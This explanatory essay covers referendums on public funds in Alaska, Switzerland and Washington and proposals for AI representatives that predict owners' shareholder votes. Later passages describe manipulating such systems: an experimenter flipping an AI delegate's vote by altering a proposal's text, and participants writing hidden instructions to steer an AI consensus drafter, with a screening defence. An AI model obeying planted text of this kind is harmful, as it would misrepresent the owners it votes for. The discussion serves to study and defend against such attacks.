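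In 1999 Alaska was using part of the Permanent Fund's earnings to pay every eligible resident a yearly dividend, while its oil income was shrinking. The governor and the legislature asked voters for advice at a special election on 14 September. The Alaska Legislature's *An Act Relating to income of the Alaska Permanent Fund* (1999) set out the ballot text, which began with a seven-part plan. Under the plan, the state would cut its budget further, leave the fund's principal untouched and keep its value in line with inflation, pay dividends of at least $1,700 for two years and about $1,340 after that, fund essential services, report yearly on spending, set up a budget task force, and impose no income tax. The question that followed was whether "a portion" of the remaining earnings should help balance the state budget.

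Ballotpedia's *Alaska 1999 ballot measures* lists 30,994 votes for the plan to tap the trust fund and 153,996 against. Reuters, in Deseret News' *Alaska voters reject plan to tap trust fund*, took this as a refusal to accept smaller dividends, which is probably right for most voters. But residents could also have voted no because they preferred an income tax, wanted deeper cuts or distrusted the word "portion". An earlier version of the bill, the Alaska Legislature's *An Act authorizing an advisory vote on a long term financial plan*, would have asked people to mark "yes" beside one or both of two plans, so politicians could have seen which one people disliked less.

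The politicians were free to ignore the advice, and eventually did. Governor Bill Walker cut the money for dividends in 2016, without a public vote, to reduce the deficit and pay for public services. In 2018 the legislature, also without a public vote, passed a law that lets the state withdraw about 5 percent of the fund's average value each year for dividends and public services combined.

### A minimum share of gold

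In Switzerland, 100,000 citizens can force a vote on a constitutional amendment by signing a petition, called a popular initiative. A vote on one such initiative, in November 2014, concerned the Swiss National Bank. The bank's job is to keep prices stable, not to earn a return for citizens, but it holds large reserves and passes profits to the cantons (the Swiss federal states) and the federal government. The bank had sold 1,550 tonnes of gold since 2000. The initiative's sponsors called the gold the people's wealth, which their parents' generations had earned.

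The Swiss Federal Council's *Erläuterungen des Bundesrates* (2014), the booklet the government sends to voters, contains the full text of the gold initiative. The Swiss National Bank would have had to hold at least 20 percent of its assets in gold, never sell any of it, and keep all of it in Switzerland. The bank then had 1,040 tonnes, just under 10 percent of its assets, and kept about 30 percent of that abroad. It would have had two years to move the gold to Switzerland and five to reach 20 percent.

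The government objected that a minimum gold share combined with a ban on sales would keep pushing the share up. Suppose the bank has assets of 500 billion francs, of which 100 billion is gold. Investors rush into the franc, and the bank creates 100 billion new francs to buy euros and hold the exchange rate down. To keep gold at 20 percent of its assets, it must also buy 25 billion of gold, which gives it 125 billion out of 625. When the rush ends, it can sell the euros but not the gold, leaving 125 billion out of 525, or 24 percent. After several such episodes, much of the bank's wealth would be in gold it could not use in a crisis. The objection mattered in 2014 because the bank had promised to buy unlimited foreign currency to keep the euro above 1.20 francs.

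The Swiss Federal Council's *Bundesratsbeschluss über das Ergebnis der Volksabstimmung vom 30. November 2014* (2015) records 580,528 votes for the initiative and 1,974,137 (77 percent) against. Turnout was 49.8 percent, and no canton voted in favour.

### Five percent of sales

In November 2020 the Swiss voted on an initiative to stop the financing of arms producers. Swiss law already banned the funding of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, cluster munitions and landmines. The Swiss Federal Council's *Popular Initiative ‘For a ban on financing war material manufacturers’* explains that the new ban would have extended to rifles, tanks and their parts, and would have stopped the national bank, foundations, the state pension scheme and other pension funds from lending to arms producers, owning their shares or investing in funds that held them.

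SwissCommunity's *Arms industry in the crossfire* gives the threshold as more than 5 percent of a company's sales. A manager could apply this rule with little more than a company's accounts, but it would give odd results. A conglomerate that sells 2 billion francs' worth of arms would pass if its total sales were 50 billion francs, because arms would make up only 4 percent of them. Yet a workshop with sales of 10 million francs would fail if 600,000 francs came from tank parts.

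The initiative lost by 1,460,650 votes to 1,081,684, with 42.5 percent in favour and a turnout of 46.95 percent, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Bundesratsbeschluss über das Ergebnis der Volksabstimmung vom 29. November 2020* (2021). The polling firm gfs.bern then surveyed people about their reasons, and its *VOX-Analyse November 2020* (2021) concludes that voters found the ban economically too risky and probably ineffective. If so, many of them judged it by its likely results, and some might have accepted a cheaper or more effective ban. A fund that wants to learn from a referendum it has lost should run a similar survey, because the vote count alone can't separate these people from voters who have no objection to arms.

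### Washington State asks again

Washington State's constitution generally forbids the state to invest public money in shares, so most of its funds hold bonds and certificates of deposit. Pension funds, workers' compensation money and a fund for people with developmental disabilities are exempt. Each new exemption needs approval from two thirds of both houses of the legislature and then a majority of voters, according to the Washington House Office of Program Research's *Summary of Senate Joint Resolution 8201* (2025). Voters approved an amendment on investing the permanent funds for higher education in 2007, according to Vote Smart, but 56 percent rejected another exemption in 2012, as The Spokesman-Review's *Resolution 8223* shows.

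In 2019 the legislature created a long-term care insurance scheme, which workers pay for out of their wages. The legislature has twice asked voters to let the scheme's fund own shares.

| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Ballot question mentions shares | Yes | No |
| Legislators for and against | 141–4 | 128–16 |
| Votes to approve | 1,738,080 | 1,105,304 |
| Votes to reject | 2,069,809 | 806,299 |
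| Approval | 45.6% | 57.8% |
| Turnout | 84% | 39% |

The Washington Secretary of State's *Engrossed Senate Joint Resolution No. 8212* (2020), from the official voters' guide, gives the 2020 question and the legislators' votes, and its *November 3, 2020 General Election Results* (2020) gives the count. For the later vote, the count comes from the Washington Secretary of State (2025) and the legislators' votes from the Washington Research Council. The turnout figures come from the University of Washington's *WA General Election results certified by the Secretary of State* and KOZE's *Washington Secretary of State Certifies 2025 General Election Results* (2025).

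The amendment won in 2025 with about 630,000 fewer votes in favor than it received when it lost in 2020. The new wording may have helped. The 2020 ballot referred to "investments in private stocks", whereas the 2025 ballot said only that the money could "be invested as authorized by law". The Washington Legislature itself wrote the new wording in *Senate Joint Resolution 8201* (2025). Voters who read further would have found shares mentioned in the Washington Attorney General's *Ballot Title and Explanatory Statement for SJR 8201* (2025), and opponents warned of gambling in an unstable market in that year's guide from the Washington Secretary of State (2025).

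Much else had changed besides the wording. The electorate was half the size, the amendment now reserved the investment income for people in the scheme, and workers had been paying into the fund since July 2023. Hasegawa (2025), a state senator who opposed both proposals, complained in *Statement by Washington State Senator Bob Hasegawa* that the only new thing was a campaign fund of a quarter of a million dollars. The election can't separate the effect of the wording from the effects of the other changes, but the state could have measured it by showing each wording to a random half of a survey sample.

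### What a yes or a no reveals about a number

| Vote | What the text fixed | What it left open | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska 1976 | Save at least 25 percent of mineral royalties | Which investments to make, and how to use the earnings | 66% |
| Alaska 1999 (advisory) | Dividends of at least $1,700 for two years, then about $1,340 | How large a "portion" of the other earnings to spend | 17% |
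| Switzerland 2014 | At least 20 percent gold, never for sale | The rest of the bank's assets | 23% |
| Switzerland 2020 | No companies with over 5 percent of sales from arms | Everything else the funds own | 43% |
| Washington 2020 and 2025 | Permission to own shares | How many shares to own | 46% and 58% |

A ballot text can be as exact as any clause in Norway's mandate, and an AI manager could check the two Swiss limits every day. But voters could only accept or reject numbers that the sponsors had picked, and none of the texts included a trade-off rate.

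A yes-or-no vote still gives some information about the number people want. Suppose a voter's ideal gold share is m, and she dislikes a share more the further it lies from m, equally in both directions. If the present share is q and the initiative proposes a larger share x, she votes yes when

m > (x + q) / 2

With q at 10 and x at 20, the dividing line is 15 percent. If the Swiss had voted only on the number, the result would mean that 77 percent of voters wanted less than 15 percent gold, but each voter's preferred share could have been 14, 10 or zero. On the same assumption, the Alaskan vote of 1976, in which the alternative to 25 percent was nothing, would mean that two thirds of voters wanted to save more than 12.5 percent.

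Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal showed in 1978 how a sponsor can exploit a yes-or-no vote. If the median voter wants the bank to hold 14 percent gold and it holds 10, she will accept anything between 10 and 18. A sponsor who would like 30 percent can therefore propose 17.9 and win. A winning number may depend mostly on how well its sponsor guessed what voters would accept. The Swiss sponsors may have guessed badly, or may have cared more about making their argument than about winning.

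### Narrowing a number down

A government could get closer to the number people want by holding several votes. Suppose Norway wanted to know what percentage of the fund to withdraw each year and took it for granted that the answer lies between 2 and 6. It could ask whether the state should withdraw more than 4 percent. After a no it would ask about 3, after a yes about 5, and so on. Each vote halves the range, so the number of votes needed is

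n = log₂(range / precision)

Narrowing the range from 4 points to 0.25 takes four votes. If the same people vote honestly each time, the process ends at the median voter's favourite.

Suppose that of 1,000 voters, 400 want 2.5 percent, 300 want 3.2 percent and 300 want 5 percent, so the median is 3.2 percent. A majority votes against more than 4 percent, for more than 3 percent, against more than 3.5 percent and against more than 3.25 percent. These votes place the median between 3 and 3.25 percent.

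Now suppose that people tire of voting. By the question about 3.5 percent, six in ten of those who want 3.2 or less stay at home, while everyone who wants 5 still votes. The question passes by 300 to 280, so the range becomes 3.5 to 4. Even if all 1,000 vote in the last round, they can't choose 3.2, because the earlier result ruled it out. Turnout in this example fell to 58 percent of its starting level, and Washington's fell further between 2020 and 2025. Presidential elections draw many people who would not turn out just for a question about a fund, so the votes in a series should at least be held on similar occasions. Switzerland holds up to four national votes a year, and turnout was just under half in both of the votes described here, but a country without the habit of frequent votes should expect a steeper fall.

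A single vote could show which payout voters prefer. Each voter could write down a percentage, and the state could adopt the median. Alternatively, one ballot could ask about 3, 4 and 5 percent, which would narrow the range to one percentage point. Swiss voters already have a limited version of this. When parliament puts its own counter-proposal beside an initiative, they may vote yes to both and say which they prefer if both pass. In 2020 parliament made no counter-proposal to the arms initiative, so voters could not choose a different threshold, such as 25 percent. Voters would still need the experts' forecast of the return before writing down a payout.

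### Changing a goal later

A goal in a constitution is harder to change than one in an ordinary law, which lawyers call entrenchment. Norway's fund has little entrenchment. A simple majority in parliament can change the fund's Act, and a simple majority was enough to suspend the ethical exclusions. Putting a goal in the Norwegian constitution would require a proposal in one parliament and a two-thirds vote in a parliament elected later.

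Some countries require more than a majority of voters. A Swiss constitutional amendment also needs a majority of cantons. On the same day as the arms vote, 50.7 percent of voters backed an initiative to make companies answer for harm to people and the environment, but it failed because only 8½ of the 23 cantonal votes were in favour. Appenzell Innerrhoden had half a cantonal vote for 12,080 eligible citizens and Zurich had one for 952,132, so each citizen of Appenzell Innerrhoden counted about 39 times as much in the cantonal result. A federation may want to protect its smaller members this way, but in a fund with equal shares the same rule would let owners in small districts overrule the majority.

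Putting a fund's rules in the constitution protects people who cannot vote yet. Alaska's legislature can decide how to use the Permanent Fund's earnings, but it cannot spend the principal without voters' approval. The protection lasts only as long as voters want it. Cole suggests that if the constitution had limited state spending more tightly during the oil boom, Alaskans might have promptly amended it.

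A fixed investment rule causes problems when circumstances change before the rule does. In January 2015, less than seven weeks after the gold vote, the Swiss National Bank gave up its exchange-rate floor. It kept buying foreign currency, and by 2021 its assets had nearly doubled, to more than a trillion francs. If the initiative had passed and the bank had followed the same policy, it would have had to hold over 200 billion francs in gold that it could never sell. In Washington, legislators agreed almost unanimously in 2020 that the care fund should be able to own shares, but getting permission took five more years.

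Alaska has tried two ways of making change possible. In 1990, voters approved a reserve fund for the state budget by 124,280 to 63,307. Three quarters of the legislature must agree before the money can be used for purposes that the amendment doesn't already allow (text in Ballotpedia's *Alaska Measure 1, Creation of Budget Reserve Fund Amendment (1990)*). Legislators repeatedly reached that threshold when oil prices fell, and spent most of the reserve. The state must also ask voters at least once every ten years whether to call a convention to revise the constitution. Anchorage Daily News' *Alaska voters reject push to hold a constitutional convention* (2022) reports that supporters campaigned that year partly on settling the yearly dispute over the dividend. The count the day after the election was 146,092 to 63,078 against (Wrangell Sentinel, *Alaska voters overwhelmingly defeat constitutional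 convention*, 2022). A convention can rewrite any part of the constitution, so even voters who wanted the dividend settled had reason to vote no.

It seems wiser to entrench an aim than a number. Norway's spending guideline works this way, so the government was able to lower the percentage in 2017 without giving up the principle. A ballot text could do the same, and could set a date for the question to return to voters.

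### Briefing the voters

Critics of referendums say that voters know too little, that sponsors bundle several questions into one, and that whoever writes the ballot has too much power. The cases above support all three complaints. Washington's 2020 voter guide included a statement that the Dow Jones index had lost over 37 percent in six weeks that spring, but no estimate of what shares might earn the fund, because the law did not require a fiscal impact statement. The gold initiative combined a minimum share, a ban on sales and a storage rule. Alaskans voted for a constitutional convention in 1970 by a margin of 439 votes, but the state's supreme court threw out the result because the wording of the question had a "significant bias" towards yes, according to 50 Constitutions' *Amendments to the Alaska Constitution*. Two years later, voters overwhelmingly rejected a convention.

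Some people conclude that politicians shouldn't ask voters at all. When Alaska's governor proposed another advisory vote on the dividend, the columnist Persily (2019) compared it to asking 12-year-olds whether they want more candy or more homework, in *The wishful thinking of ballot measures*. Owners are entitled to want their dividend, but Persily has a point about questions that mention a benefit without its cost.

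Oregon tried to inform voters better through the Citizens' Initiative Review, set up under a 2009 law. A panel of about two dozen voters drawn by lot studied a ballot measure for several days, heard both campaigns and independent experts, and wrote a one-page statement. It listed the facts the panel thought voters most needed, the best arguments on each side and how many members supported the measure. The state printed the statement in the official voters' pamphlet. A team led by John Gastil and Katherine Knobloch evaluated the review from its first year.

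In 2010 an Oregon review panel opposed longer minimum sentences for some repeat offenders by 21 votes to 3. In an online experiment, Gastil and colleagues showed the panel's statement to some voters but not others. Those who read it knew more about the measure, weighed the competing values differently and were less likely to support it. The measure still passed with about 57 percent of the vote. Only about two in five Oregon voters had heard of the reviews by the end of that campaign, so most never read the statement. In 2012 about half had heard of them.

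In later experiments, Kristinn Már and Gastil (2020) found that statements from the reviews improved people's knowledge across political camps, even where the facts went against their existing views. This is encouraging for a fund, because what voters lack is mostly factual knowledge. A panel in Washington could have explained in two sentences that "invested" meant shares and what bonds and shares had each earned over thirty years. Such a statement might also have done more than the Dutch fund's message about its panel, which gave members a percentage but no reasons.

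The Oregon panels had to take each measure as its sponsors had written it, so they could inform voters but not reduce the sponsors' control over the question. In British Columbia, citizens wrote the proposal themselves. An assembly chosen by lot designed a new voting system for the province in 2004, and the government put it to a referendum in 2005. It won 57.7 percent of the vote, short of the 60 percent the government required. A fund could let one panel choose the options and a different one write the briefing, since people who have spent months on a proposal are unlikely to describe its weaknesses well.

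## AI systems that predict or summarise what owners want

A briefing helps only the owners who read it, and in 2010 most Oregon voters had never heard of the panels that wrote briefings for them. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can read far more briefings than most people would. Researchers have proposed two uses for them. An AI representative predicts how a particular person would vote and votes on that person's behalf. A drafting system reads what many people have written and produces a statement for the group. People can reject a bad draft before it counts, but an AI representative casts its vote without that check.

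### A representative for each investor

*Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) proposes AI representatives for people who invest through mutual funds. One co-author, Hélène Landemore, also helped to design the investor assembly. The paper starts from the premise that few investors use pass-through voting, although many want a say. In a 2026 survey for Vanguard, 85 percent of 914 investors said it was important for managers to consider their preferences when voting (Almazora, 2026, *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients*).

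An investor would first tell the system about her background and her views on likely topics, partly in her own words so that it also has her reasons. For each proposal, the system would then estimate

π_i(x_i, p_k) = P(y_ik = 1 | x_i, p_k)

Here x_i is what the system knows about investor i, p_k is the proposal at company k, and y_ik is 1 if she would support it and 0 if she would oppose it. Fulay and colleagues call π_i a policy function. Her weight v_i is her holding divided by everyone's holdings, so the fund's estimated support for the proposal is

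Σ v_i π_i(x_i, p_k)

In a public fund, every weight would be the same, and the sum would be the average probability.

The proposal doesn't specify whether the fund should round each probability to a yes or a no. Suppose five owners have equal shares, and the system gives three of them a 55 percent chance of supporting a measure and the other two a 10 percent chance. With rounding, three of the five vote yes, so support is 60 percent. Without it, support is 37 percent. If the probabilities are accurate, 37 percent is the better estimate of what owners want. But an owner can object more easily to "your representative voted yes" than to 55 percent of a vote.

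Developers can build the policy function by prompting a model or by fine-tuning it. Prompting uses the same model for everyone and changes only the description of the investor. The fund can read the probability from the model's internal scores for possible answers or ask the model how confident it is. With fine-tuning, developers train the model further on people's actual choices. Earlier work by Daniel Jarrett and colleagues suggests that this improves accuracy, but a model trained only on climate and social votes may do badly on other subjects.

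Fulay and colleagues would judge any system of shareholder representation by five criteria: whether it captures each person's own priorities, how accurately the votes reflect them, whether those preferences are as good as if the person had studied the question, how much time and money it takes, and whether it engages and educates people. They think pass-through voting captures individual priorities well but demands too much of investors, while an assembly is well informed but includes very few of them. AI representatives might do well on the first four criteria but could make engagement and education worse, because people whose votes are cast automatically have less reason to pay attention. The paper is a proposal and has no results, so the case for AI representatives depends on how well models predict individuals.

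### How well models predict one person

An accuracy figure means little without a baseline. If 80 of 100 owners support a proposal, a system that guesses "yes" for everyone is right 80 percent of the time. Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, therefore measure the proportionate reduction in error:

PRE = (E₁ − E₂) / E₁

E₁ is the number of mistakes from always guessing the majority's answer, and E₂ is the number the model makes. In the example, a model that is right about 85 owners has a PRE of 0.25. A model that is right about 75 has a PRE of −0.25 because it makes more mistakes than always guessing the majority's answer.

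Shor and colleagues tested 18 models on 30 policy questions from a 2021 American survey with more than 17,000 respondents. The models beat random guessing, but the researchers consider them too inaccurate for public officials to use. The models relied heavily on party stereotypes and did much worse on less common groups, such as Black Republicans. Changing the order of the facts about a person could move estimates of public support by ten points or more. The survey was also old enough to be in the models' training data, which may have improved their results. They would not have that advantage when predicting answers to next year's shareholder proposals.

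The reliance on party matters particularly for a public fund, because if an AI representative mostly assigns each citizen her party's position, the fund learns roughly what it could already learn from an election.

Shor and colleagues described people by a few characteristics, but a representative would know more about them. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed about 1,000 Americans for two hours each and gave a model the transcripts. The model matched people's answers to a large social survey 85 percent as well as they matched their own answers two weeks later. With only demographic facts, it scored about 71 percent. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) presents a dataset of more than 2,000 people's answers to over 500 questions and reports a similar result. Models were right 71.72 percent of the time on 17 tasks, which was 87.67 percent as often as people agreed with their own earlier answers.

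Other tests suggest that personal data adds very little. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) scored how close predictions came to people's real answers, with 1 as a perfect match. Models with detailed personal data scored 0.748, models with only demographic facts scored 0.746, and random guessing scored 0.629. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, the survey firm Verasight reports that adding voter records, people's stated attitudes and a better model improved predictions of how people would vote in the 2026 midterm elections but worsened predictions of whether they approved of the president. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested predictions of personality and found that many models, with GPT-4 a partial exception, stayed close to the population average, which can give a low average error without any knowledge of the individual.

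A likely reason for the disagreement is that the new questions resembled the old ones more closely in some tests than in others. *Funhouse Mirrors* tested whether personal data helps with unfamiliar kinds of questions. An owner's views on oil companies give a model plenty of information for predicting her view of the next oil proposal, but almost none for predicting whether she would want a Japanese bank to replace its auditor. Most shareholder votes are on director elections and other routine matters, so a test on climate proposals alone would overstate how well the system represents her.

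### When errors cancel and when they don't

A fund might not mind mistakes about individuals if they cancelled out in the total, but that depends on which owners the system gets wrong. Suppose 400 of 1,000 owners support a proposal and 600 oppose it. A system that correctly identifies 72 percent of each group counts 288 real supporters and 168 opponents as supporters, a total of 456, so the proposal fails, as it should. Another system correctly identifies 90 percent of supporters but only 60 percent of opponents. It counts 360 real supporters and 240 opponents as supporters, so the proposal wrongly passes with 60 percent.

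Both systems are right about 720 of the 1,000 people, which is about the accuracy in *Twin-2K-500* and better than guessing "no" for everyone. The average therefore doesn't reveal whether a system will get the result right. A fund can correct for the bias if it knows the system's success rate among real supporters (a) and among real opponents (b). If the system reports support of q, true support is

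(q + b − 1) / (a + b − 1)

With q at 0.6, a at 0.9 and b at 0.6, this gives 0.4, the right answer. But the fund can learn a and b only by asking a random sample of owners how they would vote, and it would have to repeat this for each type of proposal. The system therefore adds to a survey instead of replacing it. Shor and colleagues similarly recommend combining the two.

### Predicting what an owner would want with more time

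Fulay and colleagues hope that AI representatives will eventually be able to predict how an investor would vote if she had the time and knowledge to study a proposal, rather than only copy her present opinions. This resembles the considered preference that the Dutch pension panel tried to find, except that the investor does not study the proposal herself.

In political theory, a representative who votes as her constituents would is a delegate, and one who uses her own judgement about their interests is a trustee. Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, compared the two roles. They had a model write biographies of 100 fictional Americans. In the delegate role, four models predicted how each of these people would vote on 15 policies. In the trustee role, they estimated how well off each person would be after a yes and after a no. In one version, they did so for each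 of the next six five-year periods, and the researchers added up the scores:

U = Σ αᵗ u_t, for t from 0 to 5

u_t is the score for one period, and α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the future. Suppose that over six periods a yes scores 40, 50, 60, 60, 60 and 60, while a no scores 60, 50, 50, 50, 50 and 50. With α at 1, yes wins by 330 to 310. With α at 0.5, no wins by about 108 to 93. The model supplies every score, but whoever sets α sets the time horizon in the owner's objective.

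On subjects where experts largely agree, giving the future more weight moved the votes towards the experts' view. Predicted support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75 percent to nearly 100. On contested subjects, the votes moved towards the answer the model gave without a biography. The share of votes matching Claude Sonnet's answer rose from 57 to 72 percent, and the share matching GPT-4o's rose from 63 to 83.

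| Profiles | Contested votes that match the model's own position: delegate | Trustee, with weight on the long term |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 19% | 62% |
| Independents | 78% | 81% |
| Democrats | 92% | 86% |

The gap between Republicans and Democrats shrank from 73 points to 24. A fund that used such trustees would find much less disagreement among its owners, and the difference would come more from the model than from the owners. Because the biographies were fictional, the experiment can't show how large this effect would be with real people. Nobody can check the delegate votes either, and the 19 percent may itself reflect a stereotype of Republicans. The four models are also old. The direction of the shift still fits a simple explanation, that a model has to fill in more itself when it has less information about the person.

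A model's own position is also hard to determine. Researchers gave nine models the official booklets for the 48 Swiss federal votes between March 2021 and March 2026 and asked them to vote. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) reports that models' left-leaning answers to abstract political questionnaires did not predict how they voted on real proposals. Two models voted no on 83 to 94 percent of the proposals, whichever side had made them. The models' consistency across languages ranged from 50 to 98 percent, so a German-speaking owner and a French-speaking owner with the same views might get different votes from the same model.

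Experts can agree that the world should cut emissions, but their agreement doesn't determine how much return a citizen would give up for it. A fund could give each owner's AI representative hundreds of choices with a stated cost in returns, far more than any survey respondent would answer, and calculate a trade-off rate from its answers. But if the owner never said how much return she would give up, the rate would come from the model. Asking it more questions would make the rate look more precise without adding information about her.

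### What asset managers use AI for

Asset managers have started to use AI in proxy voting, but to replace advisers rather than represent investors. In January 2026, JPMorgan's asset management arm stopped using proxy advisers for American shares. The Business Times' *JPMorgan replaces proxy advisers with AI for voting US shares* reports that an internal system called Proxy IQ would manage votes and analyse data on more than 3,000 annual meetings. Portfolio managers use the data to guide their votes, according to The Daily Upside's *J.P. Morgan Asset Management Votes with Its Feet on Proxy Advisors*, so people apparently still decide. *Five Ways AI Could Transform Coming Proxy Seasons*, a law firm's memo on EIN Presswire, says that Wells Fargo also uses AI to guide its votes and that AI may let managers write a separate voting policy for each fund. Separate policies would suit investors in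 an ESG fund better than one policy for the whole firm, though the manager would still write them.

*The AI Proxy Advisor* (2026) leaves owners' wishes out entirely. It trains a model on how share prices reacted to past votes, and the model recommends whichever result it predicts will be better for the share price. This turns Friedman's objective into a voting rule, which gives a fund precise instructions as long as its owners care only about return.

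Other investors may ask a chatbot how to vote. The communications consultancy Kekst CNC asked four chatbots about contested board elections from 2023 to 2025. *AI as the New Proxy Advisor* (Estin, Capuano and Fallati) reports that the chatbots supported management in 37 percent of cases on average, compared with 56 percent for the proxy adviser ISS. When the consultants repeated the same query at different times and places, individual chatbots changed their recommendation at least once in 38 percent of contests. The firm advises on communication in contested elections, so it has a reason to present chatbots as a new audience to win over. But anyone can repeat the test, and a chatbot whose recommendation depends on when or where it is asked isn't predicting what the owner wants.

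### Proposals written for the machine

Fulay and colleagues describe AI representatives as "incorruptible". A model has no career to protect and no use for a bribe, but people who want its vote could still influence it through the text it has to read.

Andrew Hall, a political scientist at Stanford, built himself an AI delegate and tested it on a shareholder proposal that asked Microsoft to report on human rights risks. In Free Systems' *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It*, he writes that it voted as he would have, for his reasons. He then flipped its vote in about ten minutes by altering the proposal's text. A second system, instructed to follow ISS's principles, agreed with ISS on over 90 percent of 35 real proposals and was harder to mislead, but he flipped one of its votes too. This is one person's experiment with a few proposals, and newer models may resist better, since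 Hall found that they often detected the tampering.

AI advice is sometimes skewed without anyone tampering with it. When Hall's group studied voting advice in Japan, every model told people with left-of-centre views to vote for the Communist Party. Hall explains in Stanford Graduate School of Business' *A ‘Radical’ Lab Races to Study AI’s Impact on Democracy* that the big newspapers block AI systems, but the party's own paper does not.

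If five million citizens have AI representatives built on the same model, one well-chosen paragraph in a proposal could mislead many of them at once and move a large part of the fund, whereas a campaigner who misleads one voter gains only one vote. Fulay and colleagues mention a related danger, that similar systems may all err in the same direction, as trading programs did in the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. A fund could reduce this danger by using several models and withholding the vote for human review when they disagree. Hall also suggests telling users when a small change in wording would flip the recommendation.

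### Drafting a statement a group can accept

A drafting system does not have to predict what each person would do. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues (2024) used a language model to draft and refine consensus statements on policy questions over several rounds. A citizens' panel could use such a system to merge overlapping proposals, which took up much of the Dutch and Norwegian panel members' time.

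For a fund, the difficulty is what such a system should aim for. Suppose three panel members rate three drafts from 0 to 10.

| Draft | Anna | Bjørn | Cecilie | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fund should take the climate seriously | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7.0 |
| The fund may give up 0.05 points of return a year to cut emissions | 9 | 8 | 3 | 6.7 |
| The fund may give up 0.2 points of return a year to cut emissions | 10 | 4 | 1 | 5.0 |

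A system that looks for the most acceptable draft picks the first one, whether it goes by the average or by the least satisfied member. Hardly anyone can object to that draft, but no manager can act on it. Norway's Future Assembly did the same without AI when it saved a proposal by removing the word "drastic". A fund should require every draft to contain a figure. The second draft would then win here, and its figure would show Cecilie what she is objecting to.

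Participants can also manipulate what an AI system drafts, because all their contributions go into it. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) uses data from a 2023 deliberation experiment in the United Kingdom to study participants who write for the model instead of for one another, to amplify one view, suppress another or redirect the consensus. The thesis examines how the success of these attacks varies with the spread of opinions and the rhetoric used. It also explores a defence that screens contributions for hidden instructions and puts opinions into a structured form before the model processes them.

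People can still protect themselves by voting on the finished text, preferably with the original contributions beside it. A minority whose view was left out can say so before the vote. Fulay and colleagues see AI representatives as something to use before or alongside assemblies, partly because nobody knows whether a model can simulate what a group would conclude after real discussion. They suggest that models representing different factions might one day debate and propose compromises. Such a compromise would still be a prediction unless the real factions voted on it.

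### Who authorised the prediction

An investor who sets up a representative, answers its questions and switches it on has authorised it. It is less clear whether people who did nothing have authorised one, and they are the reason for the proposal. Fulay and colleagues accept that a representative needs authorisation and must answer to the person it represents. In their design, the representative notifies the investor of each vote as it happens and gives its reasons. She can correct misunderstandings, add context or revise her views, and the representative uses her feedback in later votes. They also want records that outsiders can audit, and they admit that the law on who is responsible for an AI's vote is unclear.

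This answer works for someone who reads the notices, but Vanguard's funds vote more than 450 times a day on average. Fulay and colleagues suggest highlighting unexpected votes and those that touch an investor's main concerns. However, the same system that may have predicted her views wrongly would also choose which votes she sees, and any objection would come after the company had counted the vote.

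Some researchers warn that people who hand decisions to AI may gradually stop understanding how it makes them and lose their influence over the results. Fulay and colleagues reply that small investors have hardly any influence to lose. The manager already votes for them without knowing their views, so even a rough prediction might bring the votes closer to what they want. This is their better argument, and it is persuasive for a mutual fund. Citizen-owners have more to lose, because they elect the parliament that sets the fund's objective. A government that could cite the predicted wishes of every citizen would have less reason to ask them, and a citizen who disagreed would have to dispute a prediction of her own opinion.

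For owners who never answered any questions, x_i would contain little beyond age, sex and address. Predicting their votes would be close to what the Dutch pension fund did when it weighted its ballot on the assumption that young members who didn't vote thought like those who did. Weighting is ordinary and defensible, but the fund announced it as a correction to a vote and didn't claim that the absent members had voted.

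In January 2026, the head of investment management at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) encouraged advisers to let AI recommend votes based on their values, but said that people must review the output and that AI should not replace human judgement (the SEC's *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting*). In December, the SEC's chairman said that advisers stay responsible for votes even when they rely on proxy advisory firms (EconoTimes' *SEC Chair Atkins Says Advisers Retain Responsibility for Proxy Votes*, 2026). If the same holds for AI, a manager would be responsible for millions of predictions, more than any staff could check. She could still check a sample and publish the error rate for each group.

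Fulay and colleagues propose to test the predictions against investors' real votes on existing proposals, then run pilots with asset managers and follow investors over time to see whether they become more engaged or stop paying attention. Predictions of what people would want with more time need a different test, because there is no vote to compare them with. A citizens' panel could provide that test. Each member answers a survey before the panel meets and again on the last day. After the first survey, the system makes a sealed prediction of her final answers. Volunteers who were not drawn for the panel also answer both surveys, to show how much opinions change without a panel.

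A system that predicts members' final views has to be more accurate than one that copies their first answers. If 70 percent of members keep their first answer, copying is right 70 percent of the time, so a better system has to predict the views of members who change their minds or start without an opinion. At the Dutch pension fund, about half of the panel formed an opinion on sustainable investing only during the three days. A single panel of 43 people, like that one, is too small to test a system, since an accuracy of 70 percent would have a standard error of 7 points. Nine or ten panels would reduce the error to about 2 points. Even then, no system could score perfectly, because only half of the Dutch members who answered again a year later gave the same reason for their view.

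In a second test, of consent, the organisers could show owners the votes predicted for them, with reasons, and ask whether they accept those votes as their own. They would show a randomly chosen group the opposite votes instead, presented as the predictions and argued equally well, and tell them the truth afterwards. If owners accepted both about equally often, their approval would show only that the arguments were persuasive.

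## Turning the answers into an objective an AI manager can follow

Every method of asking owners produces many different answers, which somebody has to condense into one instruction. A human manager given a vague instruction can ask the board what it meant or rely on her experience of similar boards. An AI manager may have only the text, and it may be much better than a person at finding investments that fit the wording. Gaps in the text would then matter more, because the AI could choose investments that fit the instruction but not what the owners wanted. Some of the difficulty comes earlier, when the fund decides how to combine the answers.

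### Three portfolios and three ways of counting

Suppose a fund can choose among three portfolios, and everyone accepts the same measure of social benefit. If her trade-off rate is in percentage points of yearly return per unit of benefit, an owner scores each portfolio by

score = return + rate × benefit

| Portfolio | Return | Benefit | Score at a rate of 0.01 | Score at 0.03 | Score at 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
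| A | 4.0 | 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| B | 3.8 | 10 | 3.90 | 4.10 | 5.00 |
| C | 3.5 | 16 | 3.66 | 3.98 | 5.42 |

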